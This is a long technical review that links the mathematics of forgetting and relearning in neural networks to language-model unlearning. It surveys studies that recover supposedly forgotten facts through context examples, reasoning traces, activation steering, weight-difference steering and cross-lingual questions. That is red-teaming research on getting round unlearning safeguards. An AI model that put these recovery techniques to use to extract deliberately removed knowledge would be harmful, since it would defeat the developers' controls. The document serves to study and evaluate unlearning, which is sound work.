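A network with two inputs and one linear output has only two weights, so we can plot its state as a point on a plane. The pairs of weights that give the right answer to association A lie on a straight line. Those that give the right answer to association B lie on another line, and the trained network is where the lines cross. Suppose later learning moves it a fixed distance in a random direction, to a point on a circle around the crossing. Rehearsing A then moves it straight towards line A.

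Rehearsing A also brings the network closer to line B from most points on the circle, and from two thirds of them if the lines cross at 60 degrees. This fraction does not depend on the size of the circle, so the argument doesn't require the damage to be small. But the advantage shrinks as rehearsal continues, because once the network is near line A, most of the remaining damage lies along that line, where rehearsing A cannot correct it.

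To find the size of the effect, take a linear output unit with n inputs. Let **a** and **b** be the input vectors of two associations that the network once knew perfectly, and let later learning add a random amount g_i to each weight, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The errors on the two associations are now

e_A = Σ a_i g_i and e_B = Σ b_i g_i

A small gradient step on A, of size ε, changes each weight by −ε e_A a_i. It therefore changes the output for B by −ε e_A (**a**·**b**), where **a**·**b** = Σ a_i b_i, and reduces half the squared error on B by about

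ε e_A e_B (**a**·**b**)

The average of e_A e_B over the random changes is σ²(**a**·**b**), so B improves by εσ²(**a**·**b**)² on average. A step on B itself would have improved it by εσ²|**b**|⁴. For input vectors of equal length, the ratio of these averages is

transfer = (**a**·**b**)² / (|**a**|² |**b**|²) = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between the input vectors. The cosine comes in twice because the overlap between the inputs determines both how far a step on A moves the output for B and how often the movement is in the right direction.

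With inputs of 0 and 1, the formula becomes n_ab²/(n_a n_b), where n_a and n_b count the 1s in each vector and n_ab counts the positions where both have a 1. In random vectors, about half the entries are 1, and both vectors have a 1 at about a quarter of the positions. The transfer is therefore (1/4)² / (1/2 × 1/2) = 0.25, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

Hinton and Plaut get the same formula by averaging the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is slightly imprecise. That cosine is cos θ when the two errors have the same sign and −cos θ when the signs differ, and its exact average at 60 degrees is 1/6. But their value of 0.25 is correct for the ratio of average improvements, which is what they use afterward.

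A transfer of 0.25 sounds modest, but the contributions add up. If the network rehearses 50 associations, an unrehearsed one receives 50 contributions of 0.25. A rehearsed one receives its own full contribution and 49 of 0.25. The ratio is

(50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94

This agreed well with Hinton and Plaut's simulations of networks without hidden units. With 10 rehearsed associations, the same formula gives 0.77. These values apply only to the start of rehearsal and are just a guide for the network with 100 hidden units.

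### When the inputs have nothing in common

The large transfer depends on using 0 and 1 as input values. Any such vector is the sum of a shared part, whose entries are all ½, and an individual part, whose entries are +½ or −½. Damage to the weights therefore shifts the output for every input by the same amount, ½ Σ g_i, and adds an error specific to each input. For random vectors, the shift and the individual errors contribute equally to the average squared error. Rehearsing any of the associations helps remove the shift from all of them.

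If the inputs are instead independent random lists of +1 and −1, the product **a**·**b** is a sum of n random signs. Its average square is n, and each vector's squared length is also n, so the average transfer is n/n² = 1/n. For n = 1,000 that is 0.001, so rehearsing one association barely helps another.

Rehearsing many associations can still help, because a larger network can hold more of them. Rehearsing 500 in the 1,000-input network gives an initial ratio of about 0.33. Hinton and Plaut note that this ratio stays the same as the network grows, provided the number of associations grows with it and the network rehearses the same fraction of them.

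### Free-lunch learning

Those calculations describe the first small step of rehearsal. *Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) works out what happens if relearning continues until the network again reproduces the rehearsed associations perfectly. The paper uses "free-lunch learning" to mean any improvement in the associations that the network did not relearn.

Their proofs concern a linear network with n weights per output unit. The network learns n₁ + n₂ associations (at most n in total), forgets through a random change to its weights, and then relearns only n₂ of them. The proofs assume that the change is equally likely to point in any direction and doesn't depend on what the network learned. Relearning is then more likely to improve the other n₁ associations than to harm them. If the inputs are also equally likely to point in any direction, relearning removes on average a fraction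 n₂/n of the squared error on those n₁ associations.

Relearning n₂ associations moves the weights to the nearest point that satisfies them. This removes the part of the damage that lies in the n₂ directions spanned by the associations' inputs and leaves the rest. If the damage has a random direction, the removed part accounts for n₂/n of the damage's squared length on average, where n is the number of weights. In a network with 100 weights, relearning 90 associations thus removes 90 percent of the error on the other 10. With 1,000 weights and the same associations, it removes only 9 percent. The recovery lasts as long as the relearned weights do. It becomes more reliable in large networks. Jupp and Stone (2008) showed in *Free-lunch learning and directional distributions in artificial neural networks* that the probability of harm is at most 4/n₂, or 8 percent with 50 relearned associations.

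The assumption of random damage is essential. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, studied the same kind of network but made it forget by shrinking all its weights towards zero. Relearning some associations then made the others worse on average. The correction here depends on the relearned answers, which are unrelated to the others, so it only adds noise to the other answers. In the earlier model, by contrast, the errors on the relearned associations reveal part of a disturbance that affects all the associations.

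Unlearning fits neither model exactly, because a developer chooses the change to suppress particular answers. If the formula n₂/n still held, relearning 100 associations in a network with a billion weights would remove one ten-millionth of the error on the rest. A language model is not linear and has no fixed number of weights per fact, so the exact figure means little. But its small size suggests that if relearning a few facts brings back many others in a large model, the damage probably lies along directions the facts share.

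A variation on the example with 0s and 1s shows how much this matters. Suppose all the input vectors have the same length and any two are 60 degrees apart, and later learning has changed the weights only along the part that all the inputs share. Relearning 10 associations then reduces the error in the output for every other association by

(10 × 0.5) / (10 × 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 91 percent

The number of weights does not appear in this calculation.

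### What the correction needs

Fast weights look much like the temporary connections in Del Gaudio and colleagues' network, but those connections reinforce whatever state the network is in. Fast weights change in response to errors, so someone must supply the correct answers to at least some of the old questions.

In Hinton and Plaut's network, activity also goes straight from input to output, so unlike the Hopfield network, it has no passing state to capture. Instead, the fast weights approximately cancel a change in the slow weights. While they last, they improve the answers to many old questions at once, including unrehearsed ones.

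Recall of old associations can sometimes improve without retraining on any of them. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, trained a network of the same size on 100 associations, then on 5 new ones, which damaged its recall of the first set, and then on 5 more that were unrelated to either set. Recall of the original 100 improved after the first sweep of this last training in 241 of 380 runs, or 63 percent. The share fell below half after the fifth sweep. Their explanation is again geometric: in a space with many dimensions, moving the damaged weights towards an unrelated target usually brings them slightly closer, at first, to their values before the damage.

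Harvey and Stone reported how many runs improved but not by how much, so the gains may have been tiny. Still, an experiment meant to show that a few correct old answers cause recovery needs a control that trains on unrelated answers. Stone and Jupp's 2007 proofs predict less recovery on average from learning new associations than from relearning old ones.

### A common shift in a language model

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found the shared kind of damage in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B, with each group's hometowns, employers and other details drawn from its own lists. They then trained it on new people whose details came only from B's lists. Recall of group A collapsed, then partly recovered as this training continued,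 even though group A never appeared again. It later declined slowly.

In their explanation, the hidden states for old and new questions shift together early in the new training, in a direction that favours answers from B's list. The network rescales each hidden state to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the part that identifies the individual answer. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with recalling them too, and further training reduces it.

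To test this, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in the output scores across all of group A's facts of one type, such as hometowns, and subtracted that average from each person's scores. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The average is the same for everyone, so it cannot have supplied any one person's hometown.

They then trained OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, on new facts. They removed the largest component of the change in each weight matrix, which is a matrix built from one input direction and one output direction. Removing it restored most of the old facts that the model had stopped recalling, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The method worked even when the new facts were about real products, a case in which continued training never brought the old facts back.

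This correction doesn't require the old answers or an error signal, but it does require the earlier weights to calculate the change. The experiments used only one pretrained model and ordinary training on new facts. Palit and colleagues did not test unlearning by refusal, which could plausibly cause a similar shift because it teaches nearly the same new answer to every forget-set question.

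## Context and attention as a language model's temporary memory

The corrections by Hinton and Plaut and by Palit and colleagues both change weights, but a language model's weights stay fixed while it answers a question. Del Gaudio and colleagues' network also has temporary connections, A(t). Their counterpart in a language model would have to build up from recent activity and then affect later activity as a connection would. The keys and values that attention stores for each token are the closest match.

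### Attention as a set of temporary connections

Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, worked with a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and carries a hidden state **h** from each step to the next. They added a matrix of fast weights, A, which changes after every step:

A(t) = λ A(t−1) + η **h**(t) **h**(t)ᵀ

The product **h** **h**ᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is h_i h_j, so this is a Hebbian rule. The factor λ makes old entries fade, and η sets the strength of new ones. The Hopfield network's plasticity rule becomes the same formula if the activity stays constant during each step of length Δ, with λ = e^(−Δ/p) and η = (1 − λ)k/N. Ba and colleagues usually set λ to 0.95, which corresponds to a plasticity timescale p of about 20 steps.

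If A starts at zero, its effect on a hidden state **h** is

A(t)**h** = η Σ_τ λ^(t−τ) **h**(τ) [**h**(τ)·**h**]

The sum runs over all past steps τ, so the fast weights add the past hidden states to the network's input, giving the most weight to recent states and to those that resemble the present one. Ba and colleagues point out that this is a form of attention.

The plastic Hopfield network's temporary input also weights past outputs by C(t,s), the similarity between the network's activity at times t and s. So the trampoline works by attention to the network's own past states.

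Ba and colleagues tested their fast weights on strings of letters and digits. After "c9k8j3f1??c", for example, the right answer is 9, the digit that followed the first "c". With 20 hidden units, the fast-weights network got 1.8 percent of the strings wrong, compared with 60.8 percent for an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network. The pairs were random and different in every string, so the trained weights could not contain the answer. The experiment shows that fast weights can hold facts from the input, but it does not show that they can bring back facts from training.

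Attention in a language model differs from this in using separate keys, values and queries. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, start from the usual formula, in which three trained matrices turn each token's hidden state into a key **k**, a value **v** and a query **q**, and the softmax of the products **k**·**q** sets the weight of each value. If one leaves out the softmax, the output at token t is

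**y**_t = Σ_j **v**_j (**k**_j·**q**_t) = (Σ_j **v**_j **k**_jᵀ) **q**_t

The sum in the last pair of brackets is a matrix that doesn't depend on the query. Calling it F, one can update it token by token:

F_t = F_(t−1) + **v**_t **k**_tᵀ, and **y**_t = F_t **q**_t

Models that use this kind of attention, called linear attention, don't need to keep the separate keys and values. In practice, they often apply another function to the keys and queries and divide by a normalizing sum, but F keeps the same form. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes such a matrix as a set of synapses whose strengths change with the input and hold a short-term memory.

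| | Plastic Hopfield network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent store | the connections J | the trained weights |
| What each moment adds | (k/N) φ_i φ_j, the activity paired with itself | v_i k_j, a value paired with a key |
| Decay | by a factor e^(−t/p) | none in the basic version |
| What the matrix multiplies | the present activity | the present query |
| What happens next | the same connections act on the changed activity | the result goes on to the next layer, which has its own matrix |

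This kind of temporary memory can become overloaded. Suppose F holds two pairs whose keys have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. A query equal to the first key then returns **v**_1 + 0.5**v**_2, which is the right value plus half of the wrong one. The keys must be at right angles to avoid this, and a d-dimensional space has room for only d such keys. Schlag and colleagues therefore expect errors once the text is longer than d tokens.

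Their remedy is to correct F rather than just add to it. The model first looks up the value **v̄** = F**k** that the matrix currently returns for the new key. It then adds β(**v** − **v̄**)**k**ᵀ to F, where β lies between 0 and 1. If β = 1 and the key has length 1, the matrix then returns exactly **v** for that key. This rule is closer to Hinton and Plaut's fast weights, which also learn from errors. But the target value **v** comes from the text, so the correction improves the memory of the text and cannot repair damage to the trained weights.

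### The link to newer Hopfield networks

Most language models keep the softmax. There is a second link to Hopfield networks for them, and it puts the text in a different role. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) studies a network with continuous states and the update

**q**_new = X softmax(β Xᵀ**q**)

where the columns of X are the stored patterns and **q** is the present state. Here β sets how strongly the network favours the best match. Repeating the update lowers an energy, as in the classic network, though the energy function is a different one.

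The softmax greatly reduces interference. A classic network of 64 neurons with values of ±1 can store about 9 random patterns. Suppose a network of the same size uses the softmax with β = 1/√64, stores 100 random patterns, and starts at one of them. The dot product of that pattern with itself is 64, so its weight before normalization is e⁸, or about 2,980. The other 99 patterns get about 1.65 each on average, or 163 together. The correct pattern therefore makes up about 95 percent of the new state.

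This update is the same calculation as softmax attention if β is 1 divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) adds that the attention layer must have a single head (most have several that work in parallel) and projection matrices that leave the vectors unchanged.

In this comparison, the stored patterns are the keys of the text, and the recalled "memory" is an earlier token. The text corresponds to J here, although it corresponded to A in the comparison with plasticity. The result therefore explains how a model can find one sentence in a long document, but not how it finds a fact in its trained weights. It also doesn't imply that the fact is an attractor.

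### Where the comparison with plasticity breaks down

The plastic Hopfield network pairs its activity with itself, so the matrix A is symmetric and reinforces the state that produced it. In a language model, trained matrices turn the same hidden state into a key and a different value, so the matrix F is generally not symmetric, and its output may look nothing like the state that created the entry. The proof that the joint energy L always falls requires symmetric connections and the exact form of the plasticity rule, so it does not apply to language models.

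In the trampoline analogy, a dip also needs time to form and act on the activity, but a language model passes each token through its layers only once, and each layer has its own keys and values. The temporary memory at layer 10 grows with each token, but it doesn't act again on a hidden state that has moved on to layer 11. Unlike ordinary language models, the model by Ba and colleagues has a settling phase, in which the fast weights act repeatedly on one hidden state before the next input arrives.

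However, learned projections allow a language model, unlike the plastic Hopfield network with J = 0, to add facts from its trained weights to its temporary memory of the prompt. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Geva and others that treats the parts of each layer outside attention as stores of facts, which add information to the hidden states. If a prompt mentions Hogwarts, the vectors at that word may therefore carry facts about Harry Potter that the prompt does not contain, and attention at later layers can pass these facts on to later tokens.

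During generation, a model's output becomes part of its context, so later tokens can attend to it. If the model briefly enters a state from which it can produce a fact, and writes that fact down, the fact remains available after the hidden state has gone. This is probably the closest thing to a trampoline in an ordinary language model. But a wrong name also stays in the text, just as strong plasticity can preserve a poor cue.

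### Do examples bring back forgotten answers?

If context can act as a cue, a few facts about a topic might help an unlearned model recall others, much as rehearsing 10 associations helped Hinton and Plaut's network recall the other 90. Peleg and colleagues tested this without changing the weights, using three models (LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three topics (Harry Potter, Star Wars and William Shakespeare).

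They applied five unlearning methods: gradient ascent, RMU, direct preference optimization, and negative preference optimization with and without a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other subjects. RMU distorts hidden states. Direct preference optimization trains the model to favour retain-set answers over forget-set ones. One of the 45 combinations has no results.

Each test had 25 questions. Before each question, the researchers placed five others on the same topic with their correct answers. They counted a reply as correct if its ROUGE score, the measure of word overlap used in TOFU, was at least 0.30. The result is the change in accuracy compared with asking the questions alone, so one extra correct answer raises it by 0.04.

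There was almost no recovery. The change ranged from −0.12 to +0.08. Fifteen models improved, 6 got worse and 23 stayed the same. The average gain was 0.008, or about a fifth of a question.

That is weak evidence of deep forgetting, because the same examples barely helped the original models. Across the nine combinations of original model and topic, gains ranged from 0 to 0.12 and averaged 0.04, or one question in 25. Such small gains leave little room to detect recovery in the models trained to forget.

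The measure of forgetting has a similar problem. Peleg and colleagues treated a topic as forgotten if the ROUGE score on the forget set was below 0.10 and the model kept at least 80 percent of its score on other subjects. Five of the nine unmodified cases were already below 0.10. LLaMA-3-8B scored 0.062 on Harry Potter before unlearning and 0.063 after RMU, so it counted as having forgotten the topic even though its score had not dropped. Yet the original model answered 31 percent of a different set of Harry Potter questions correctly, so it knew something about the books that the forget-set score did not measure.

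#### Fragmented hidden states

The experiment mainly aimed to predict recovery from the hidden states. For each question, Peleg and colleagues wrote a second version without the identifying names, for instance with "the protagonist" in place of Harry Potter. They subtracted the second version's hidden state from the original's, which should leave a vector that reflects the topic rather than the wording. They then split the vectors into ten batches, took the average direction of each batch, and measured how far apart the ten directions were, which they call fragmentation. A score of 0 means that the directions are all the same, and scores near 2 mean that they are unrelated.

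Among the unlearned models, the more fragmented ones tended to gain less from examples (rank correlation −0.51). Peleg and colleagues suggest that recovery through context needs a single coherent direction for the topic. This is plausible, but the gains took only five different values, and more than half were zero.

The correlation also depends heavily on differences between topics. Shakespeare accounts for 10 of the 15 gains, and it was the least fragmented topic in all three models before any unlearning. Within a single topic, the correlation in the published results is only about −0.25 for Harry Potter, −0.31 for Star Wars and −0.19 for Shakespeare. With 14 or 15 models per topic, none of these is clearly different from zero. Much of the overall correlation may therefore come from the topic rather than from how thoroughly a model had forgotten it.

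It is also unclear whether fragmentation measures knowledge. In all ten models that Peleg and colleagues tested in an earlier experiment, fragmentation was much higher for TOFU's invented authors, whom the models had never encountered, than for Harry Potter. But the Harry Potter questions share one cast of characters, while the 100 TOFU questions were a random sample from a benchmark with 200 authors. The directions might scatter because the names differ, even in a model that knew every author well. Gradient ascent on Harry Potter also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's fragmentation from 0.534 to 0.275. If fragmentation did measure knowledge, this would mean that unlearning had made the model's knowledge more coherent.

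### Names that reappear in the reasoning

A description can be a better cue than a few examples. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests whether a model can recognize a person without being given the name. A question might mention someone who founded a company to dig tunnels, then list four statements about business leaders. The model has to choose the statement about the same person, here Elon Musk, and would be right 25 percent of the time by guessing.

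Maharjan and Liu tried to remove easier ways to find the answer. In the first version of the benchmark, models could match "she" in the question with the only woman among the options, or rule out people from the wrong period. The final version replaces names and pronouns with "the subject", and its wrong options describe people of the same gender as the right person and from within 25 years of that person's time.

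The researchers then made two models unlearn Musk, using 300 questions and answers that named him. They tested the resulting models on questions that the original model had solved by naming Musk in its reasoning, so the original score was necessarily 100 percent. Some of the drop after unlearning may be ordinary variation, since a model that solves a question once may fail it the next time even without unlearning.

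Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, still chose the correct answer 58 to 69 percent of the time, depending on the unlearning method. It named Musk in 90 to 94 percent of its reasoning traces. In one trace, it wrote that Musk started the tunnelling company, then used this to link him to the solar energy firm SolarCity. The question does not contain Musk's name, so the model's weights must still link the descriptions to his name.

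Whether direct recall had collapsed depends on the measure. The perplexity of the correct answers rose from 2.5 to between 70 and 2,531. Perplexity is 1 divided by the typical probability the model gives to each correct token, so these answers had become far less likely. But the words the model produced changed much less with two of the three methods. Its ROUGE score fell from 0.31 to 0.27 after gradient ascent, and to 0.28 after gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers.

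Only negative preference optimization reduced the score substantially, to 0.11. It also reduced the score on retained subjects from 0.27 to 0.10, so the model had lost much of its general ability to answer direct questions. It still named Musk in 92 percent of its traces. This is strong evidence that the link from description to name survived, but weaker evidence that it survived a precise removal of facts about Musk.

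The knowledge might survive because the unlearning questions named a person and asked for facts about them, whereas the benchmark requires the model to work out the name from a fact. Training against recall in one direction doesn't necessarily remove recall in the other.

#### Does writing the name help?

Once the name is in the trace, later tokens can attend to it. To test whether this matters, Maharjan and Liu took 50 questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly and told it not to mention the person's name while thinking. Accuracy fell from 100 to 63 percent. They conclude that the model uses the written name to connect the two facts.

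The fall is probably too large to be chance, but there is no suitable baseline to compare it with. The model had already answered all the questions correctly, so some decline was likely on any second attempt. The instruction may also have disrupted its reasoning in other ways. A better baseline would be the model's score when told not to write an equally common but irrelevant word. 63 percent is still well above 25 percent, so the model often answered correctly without writing the name, or perhaps ignored the instruction.

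Before unlearning, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points for every group of people tested. It raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 7 to 19 points for famous people but lowered it by 3 to 7 points for obscure ones. This would be expected if writing makes the model stick to an early guess, which helps when the model is already close to the right person and hurts when it isn't. Another possible explanation is that Llama-3-8B reasons less reliably about unfamiliar people.

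After unlearning, Llama-3-8B scored 35 to 40 percent on questions about Musk. With gradient ascent, it never named him. But its accuracy on questions about other people also fell, to between 37 and 52 percent, so this looks more like general damage than targeted erasure, and a damaged model can fail to use a cue for many reasons.

#### People the model never names

Maharjan and Liu repeated the test for other people, using Qwen3-8B and negative preference optimization. For famous people, the model named the person in at least 74 percent of the traces. Naming the person did not always help the model choose the right statement. For one well-known entertainer, it produced the name in 77 percent of cases but chose the right statement in only 37 percent.

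The pattern was the opposite for obscure people. The model never named them, yet its accuracy was 60 to 90 percent. Maharjan and Liu interpret this as knowledge that links two facts without using the person's name.

The four-option format makes these results hard to interpret because the prompt contains the correct answer, and the model only has to judge which statement best fits the description. Even a reader who has never heard of a minor athlete might match two facts about that athlete because they concern the same kind of career. There were also probably few questions, given scores such as 60, 62.5 and 90 percent. Showing that the answers came from surviving knowledge would require giving the same questions to a model that had never learned about these people. The naming results for famous people are more convincing because the model had to produce a name it had not been shown.

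### Helping a model find a fact, or telling it

Context can also make a model behave as if it knew something that is absent from its weights. *UnUnlearning* (2024) uses its title to name what happens when someone puts unlearned knowledge back into the prompt and the model uses it like any other text. The problem remains even with exact unlearning, which retrains the model without the unwanted data. The paper concludes that preventing unwanted answers also requires filtering content while the model is in use.

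A model's ability to answer from information in its prompt matters for safety, but it is not evidence that the model still stores that information. Suppose a TOFU model has unlearned the invented author Carmen Montenegro. If the prompt says that she writes historical fiction, a correct answer about her genre shows only that the model can use the prompt. If the prompt instead gives her birthplace and the model answers correctly, the birthplace may have helped it retrieve a stored fact, or it may have made historical fiction easy to guess.

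To separate these cases, one gives the unlearned model and the retain model the same questions with and without the context and calculates

(unlearned with context − unlearned without) − (retain with context − retain without)

If the context raises the unlearned model's accuracy from 10 to 60 percent and the retain model's from 10 to 55, a model that never saw the forget set can gain 45 of the 50 points. Only the remaining 5 points could be evidence of a surviving trace. If the unlearned model gains no more than the retain model, the trace may still be there, because unlearning can also teach a model to refuse or to ignore text about the topic.

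Neither Peleg and colleagues nor Maharjan and Liu had such a retain model for their real-world topics. They also did not test the trampoline itself, because both added text to the prompt, whereas the temporary connections in the plastic Hopfield network receive only the network's own activity.

A closer test would freeze an unlearned model, ask it a forget-set question without a hint, and add a decaying Hebbian matrix to one of its layers. The layer would have to run several times on the same token, as in Ba and colleagues' settling phase, so that the matrix could act on the state that created it. If the analogy holds, accuracy should rise and then fall as the matrix gets stronger, and the rise should be larger in the unlearned model than in the retain model.

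Ordinary language models are not trained to run a layer repeatedly, so a failure would be hard to interpret. A recurrent-depth model would be a fairer choice because it learns to pass each token through the same layers many times. Its hidden states could approach a stored fact over these repeated passes, if they do so at all.

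## Steering an unlearned model towards what it used to say

Researchers can change a language model's hidden states through the prompt, but they can also change them directly by adding or subtracting a vector at certain layers while the model runs. This leaves the weights and the prompt unchanged. Such a steering vector has an effect only while someone applies it, much as the temporary connections in Del Gaudio and colleagues' network last only while activity sustains them. To tell whether a recovered answer came from the weights, the vector or a good guess, we need to know what the vector contains.

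### A vector that points towards Harry Potter

In *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Llama-2-7B that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter by fine-tuning it on altered facts about the series. Their test used 62 questions that the original model answered easily, such as who Harry Potter's best male friend is.

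For each question Q, they made N anonymized versions by replacing the telling names and terms with unrelated ones. The steering vector is

S(Q) = A(Q) − (1/N) Σ_n A(Q*_n)

where A is the hidden state just before the model produces the first token of its answer, and Q*_n is one of the anonymized versions. As in Peleg and colleagues' measurements, the shared wording largely cancels, which leaves the effect of the Harry Potter names. Seyitoğlu and colleagues added a multiple of this vector while the model produced the first token, then let it continue on its own.

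The vector comes from the same layer and position at which they added it. If Ā* is the average state for the anonymized questions and c is the strength, the new state is A(Q) + c[A(Q) − Ā*]. Steering therefore exaggerates whatever effect the names already have. In the main experiment this happened just before the final layer, where the hidden state is already close to a prediction of the next word. Ignoring that last layer, the scores for the words in the vocabulary become

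V_new = V(Q) + c[V(Q) − V̄*]

Suppose "Ron" scores 3 on the real question and averages 0 on the anonymized ones, while "Jack" scores 5 on both. The unsteered model ranks "Jack" first. Adding the difference once raises "Ron" to 6 and leaves "Jack" at 5. The vector adds only what the unlearned model computes from the question, but it can raise a weakly associated answer to first place.

To measure the effect, Seyitoğlu and colleagues sampled 2,000 short answers to each question. They scored each answer by how often its most common word occurred in the whole sample, assuming that a model will often generate information it has learned. They then calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.98 for the original model, 0.75 for the unlearned model, and 0.92 for the unlearned model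 with steering.

Steering closed about three quarters of the gap, although an AUC of 0.92 does not mean that the right answer ranked first for 92 percent of the questions. Without steering, the unlearned model scored 0.75 and still produced right answers now and then, so steering mostly strengthened answers it already sometimes gave. Results got slightly worse on a few questions.

The method failed on two other models. In Phi-1.5, a smaller model that had unlearned two of TOFU's invented authors, right answers became rarer or stayed as rare as before for almost all of the 40 questions. Seyitoğlu and colleagues also tested steering on GPT2-XL after editing it with ROME, which changes a model's weights to replace a fact with a falsehood. Steering moved the model away from the false answer and made its predictions more even, but did not restore the true answer.

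In two of the ROME examples, the true answer was among the most likely words. One prompt was about the citizenship of Tapio Kantanen, and Seyitoğlu and colleagues attribute the result to his name, which suggests Finland even without any information about him. Their vector amplifies the effect of names, so it also amplifies such hints. This is less of a concern with Harry Potter, since the name "Harry" does not in itself suggest "Ron".

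#### A wrong author and an invented planet

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, had much less success with the same Harry Potter model. They subtracted the original model's weights from the unlearned model's and found the directions in which unlearning had changed each layer's output most. When activity along one of these directions left its normal range, they removed that component from the hidden state. The method requires the original weights but no questions about Harry Potter.

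Zhong and Raghunathan describe the model as quite resistant and give one example instead of a score. When asked which creature Aragog is, the unsteered model described a mysterious healing creature from a "Harry Huggins" story. With steering, it named the Harry Potter series but gave the author as R.L. Stine and described Aragog as a giant, intelligent, spider-like creature from the planet Hexaria. They suggest that training on false facts had changed the model at a deeper level.

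Aragog is a giant spider, so the steered reply answers the question correctly, but it also adds invented details. The model could have guessed the answer, since the name sounds like "arachnid".

This was not a strict replication, because Zhong and Raghunathan removed directions found in the weights instead of adding one found in the activations. They also judged longer replies, whereas Seyitoğlu and colleagues stopped each answer after 10 tokens and looked for a keyword. A reply that began with the right name and then invented a planet would therefore have passed the keyword test. Both results are consistent with a partial recovery, in which single associations come back without the related knowledge.

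Zhong and Raghunathan's method restored much of the test performance of a model unlearned with RMU, which does not teach false facts. So reversing the change that unlearning made can work, but not for every kind of unlearning.

### Asking in one language and answering in another

Translating a question alters the hidden states more gently, because it changes the words but keeps the meaning. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on TOFU's invented authors in one or more of the five languages. Their main unlearning method then trained the models to prefer replies such as "I'm not sure" to the true answers about two of these authors.

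A separate model scored replies in any language by judging whether the reply and the true answer imply each other. It agreed with human annotators 89 percent of the time. In a check on three of the languages, ROUGE, the word-overlap score from TOFU, agreed with the annotators only 62 to 68 percent of the time.

Before any unlearning, a Qwen model fine-tuned in English scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about the authors, but only 10 to 15 in the other languages. Xiang and colleagues asked such models questions in one language and told them to answer in the language they were fine-tuned in. For the English-trained model, this raised the score by 61 points on German questions and by 27 to 30 points on Chinese, Russian and Turkish ones. The model had evidently been able to retrieve the facts when asked in German, but had failed to express them in German. For a model fine-tuned in Chinese,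 the gains were only 10 to 12 points.

Xiang and colleagues seem to have measured these gains before unlearning, so the gains are not recovered memories. They do show that a model can store a fact and find it from a given question, yet fail to produce it for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

Unlearning in one language also caused forgetting in another. A Qwen model fine-tuned in Turkish scored 99 on Turkish questions and 11 on English ones. Unlearning with English questions, which it could barely answer, lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to a representation of meaning that the languages share. Alternatively, the model may have learned to refuse whenever it saw the authors' names, which look much the same in English and Turkish. Unlearning in German, which also uses Latin letters, lowered the Turkish score by 29 points, while unlearning in Chinese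 or Russian, which use other scripts, lowered it by only 16 or 17.

#### What a change of language recovers after unlearning

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, ran the test after unlearning and compared the results with retain models. They fine-tuned three families of models in 27 languages, unlearned the facts in the same language, and tested up to 174 combinations of language and script. The access that remains is

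R = (p_unlearned − p_retain) / (p_full − p_retain)

where p is the average probability that each model gives to the correct answer. A value of 0 matches the retain model, and 1 matches the full model. The table gives the share removed, 1 − R, as a percentage, except in the last column. SimNPO is a simpler form of negative preference optimization, and GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

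| Method | Same language throughout | Only the question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 49.2 |
| GradDiff | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 | 26.2 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 75.4 |

When both question and answer were in another language, RMU left about a third of the access, but that third was only about 0.03 in probability. Fine-tuning had raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.09 in the other languages, compared with 0.82 in the training language. GradDiff removed more than 100 percent of the access, so the correct answers became less likely than in a model that had never encountered them. This means the model had learned to avoid the answers.

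Some individual cases differ sharply from the averages. Skow and colleagues trained a model to forget the genre of the invented author Kalkidan Abera, using questions in Hindi written in Latin letters. The probability of the correct answer to one such question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When the same question was written in the usual Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955, so the model almost certainly still stored the answer.

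Asking questions in another language does not always recover forgotten information. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, put plain TOFU questions in seven other languages to unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and only 2.95 percent of the tests revealed forgotten information. That low figure is hard to interpret if the model could barely answer in those languages to begin with, like Xiang and colleagues' English-trained Qwen. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that forgetting also depended on the pair of languages in three other models. It often carried over between related languages but much less across distant ones and different scripts, and it could be stronger in one direction than in the other.

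### Where unlearning changes the hidden states

Xiang and colleagues compared the hidden states of the full and unlearned models at the last token of the same question. The two states pointed in nearly the same direction through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, with a somewhat larger difference for Chinese, then diverged sharply in the later layers. An English question and its translation also had similar states through most of the network, and unlearning barely affected this similarity until the late layers. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly blocks the last steps, in which the model turns its internal representation into words.

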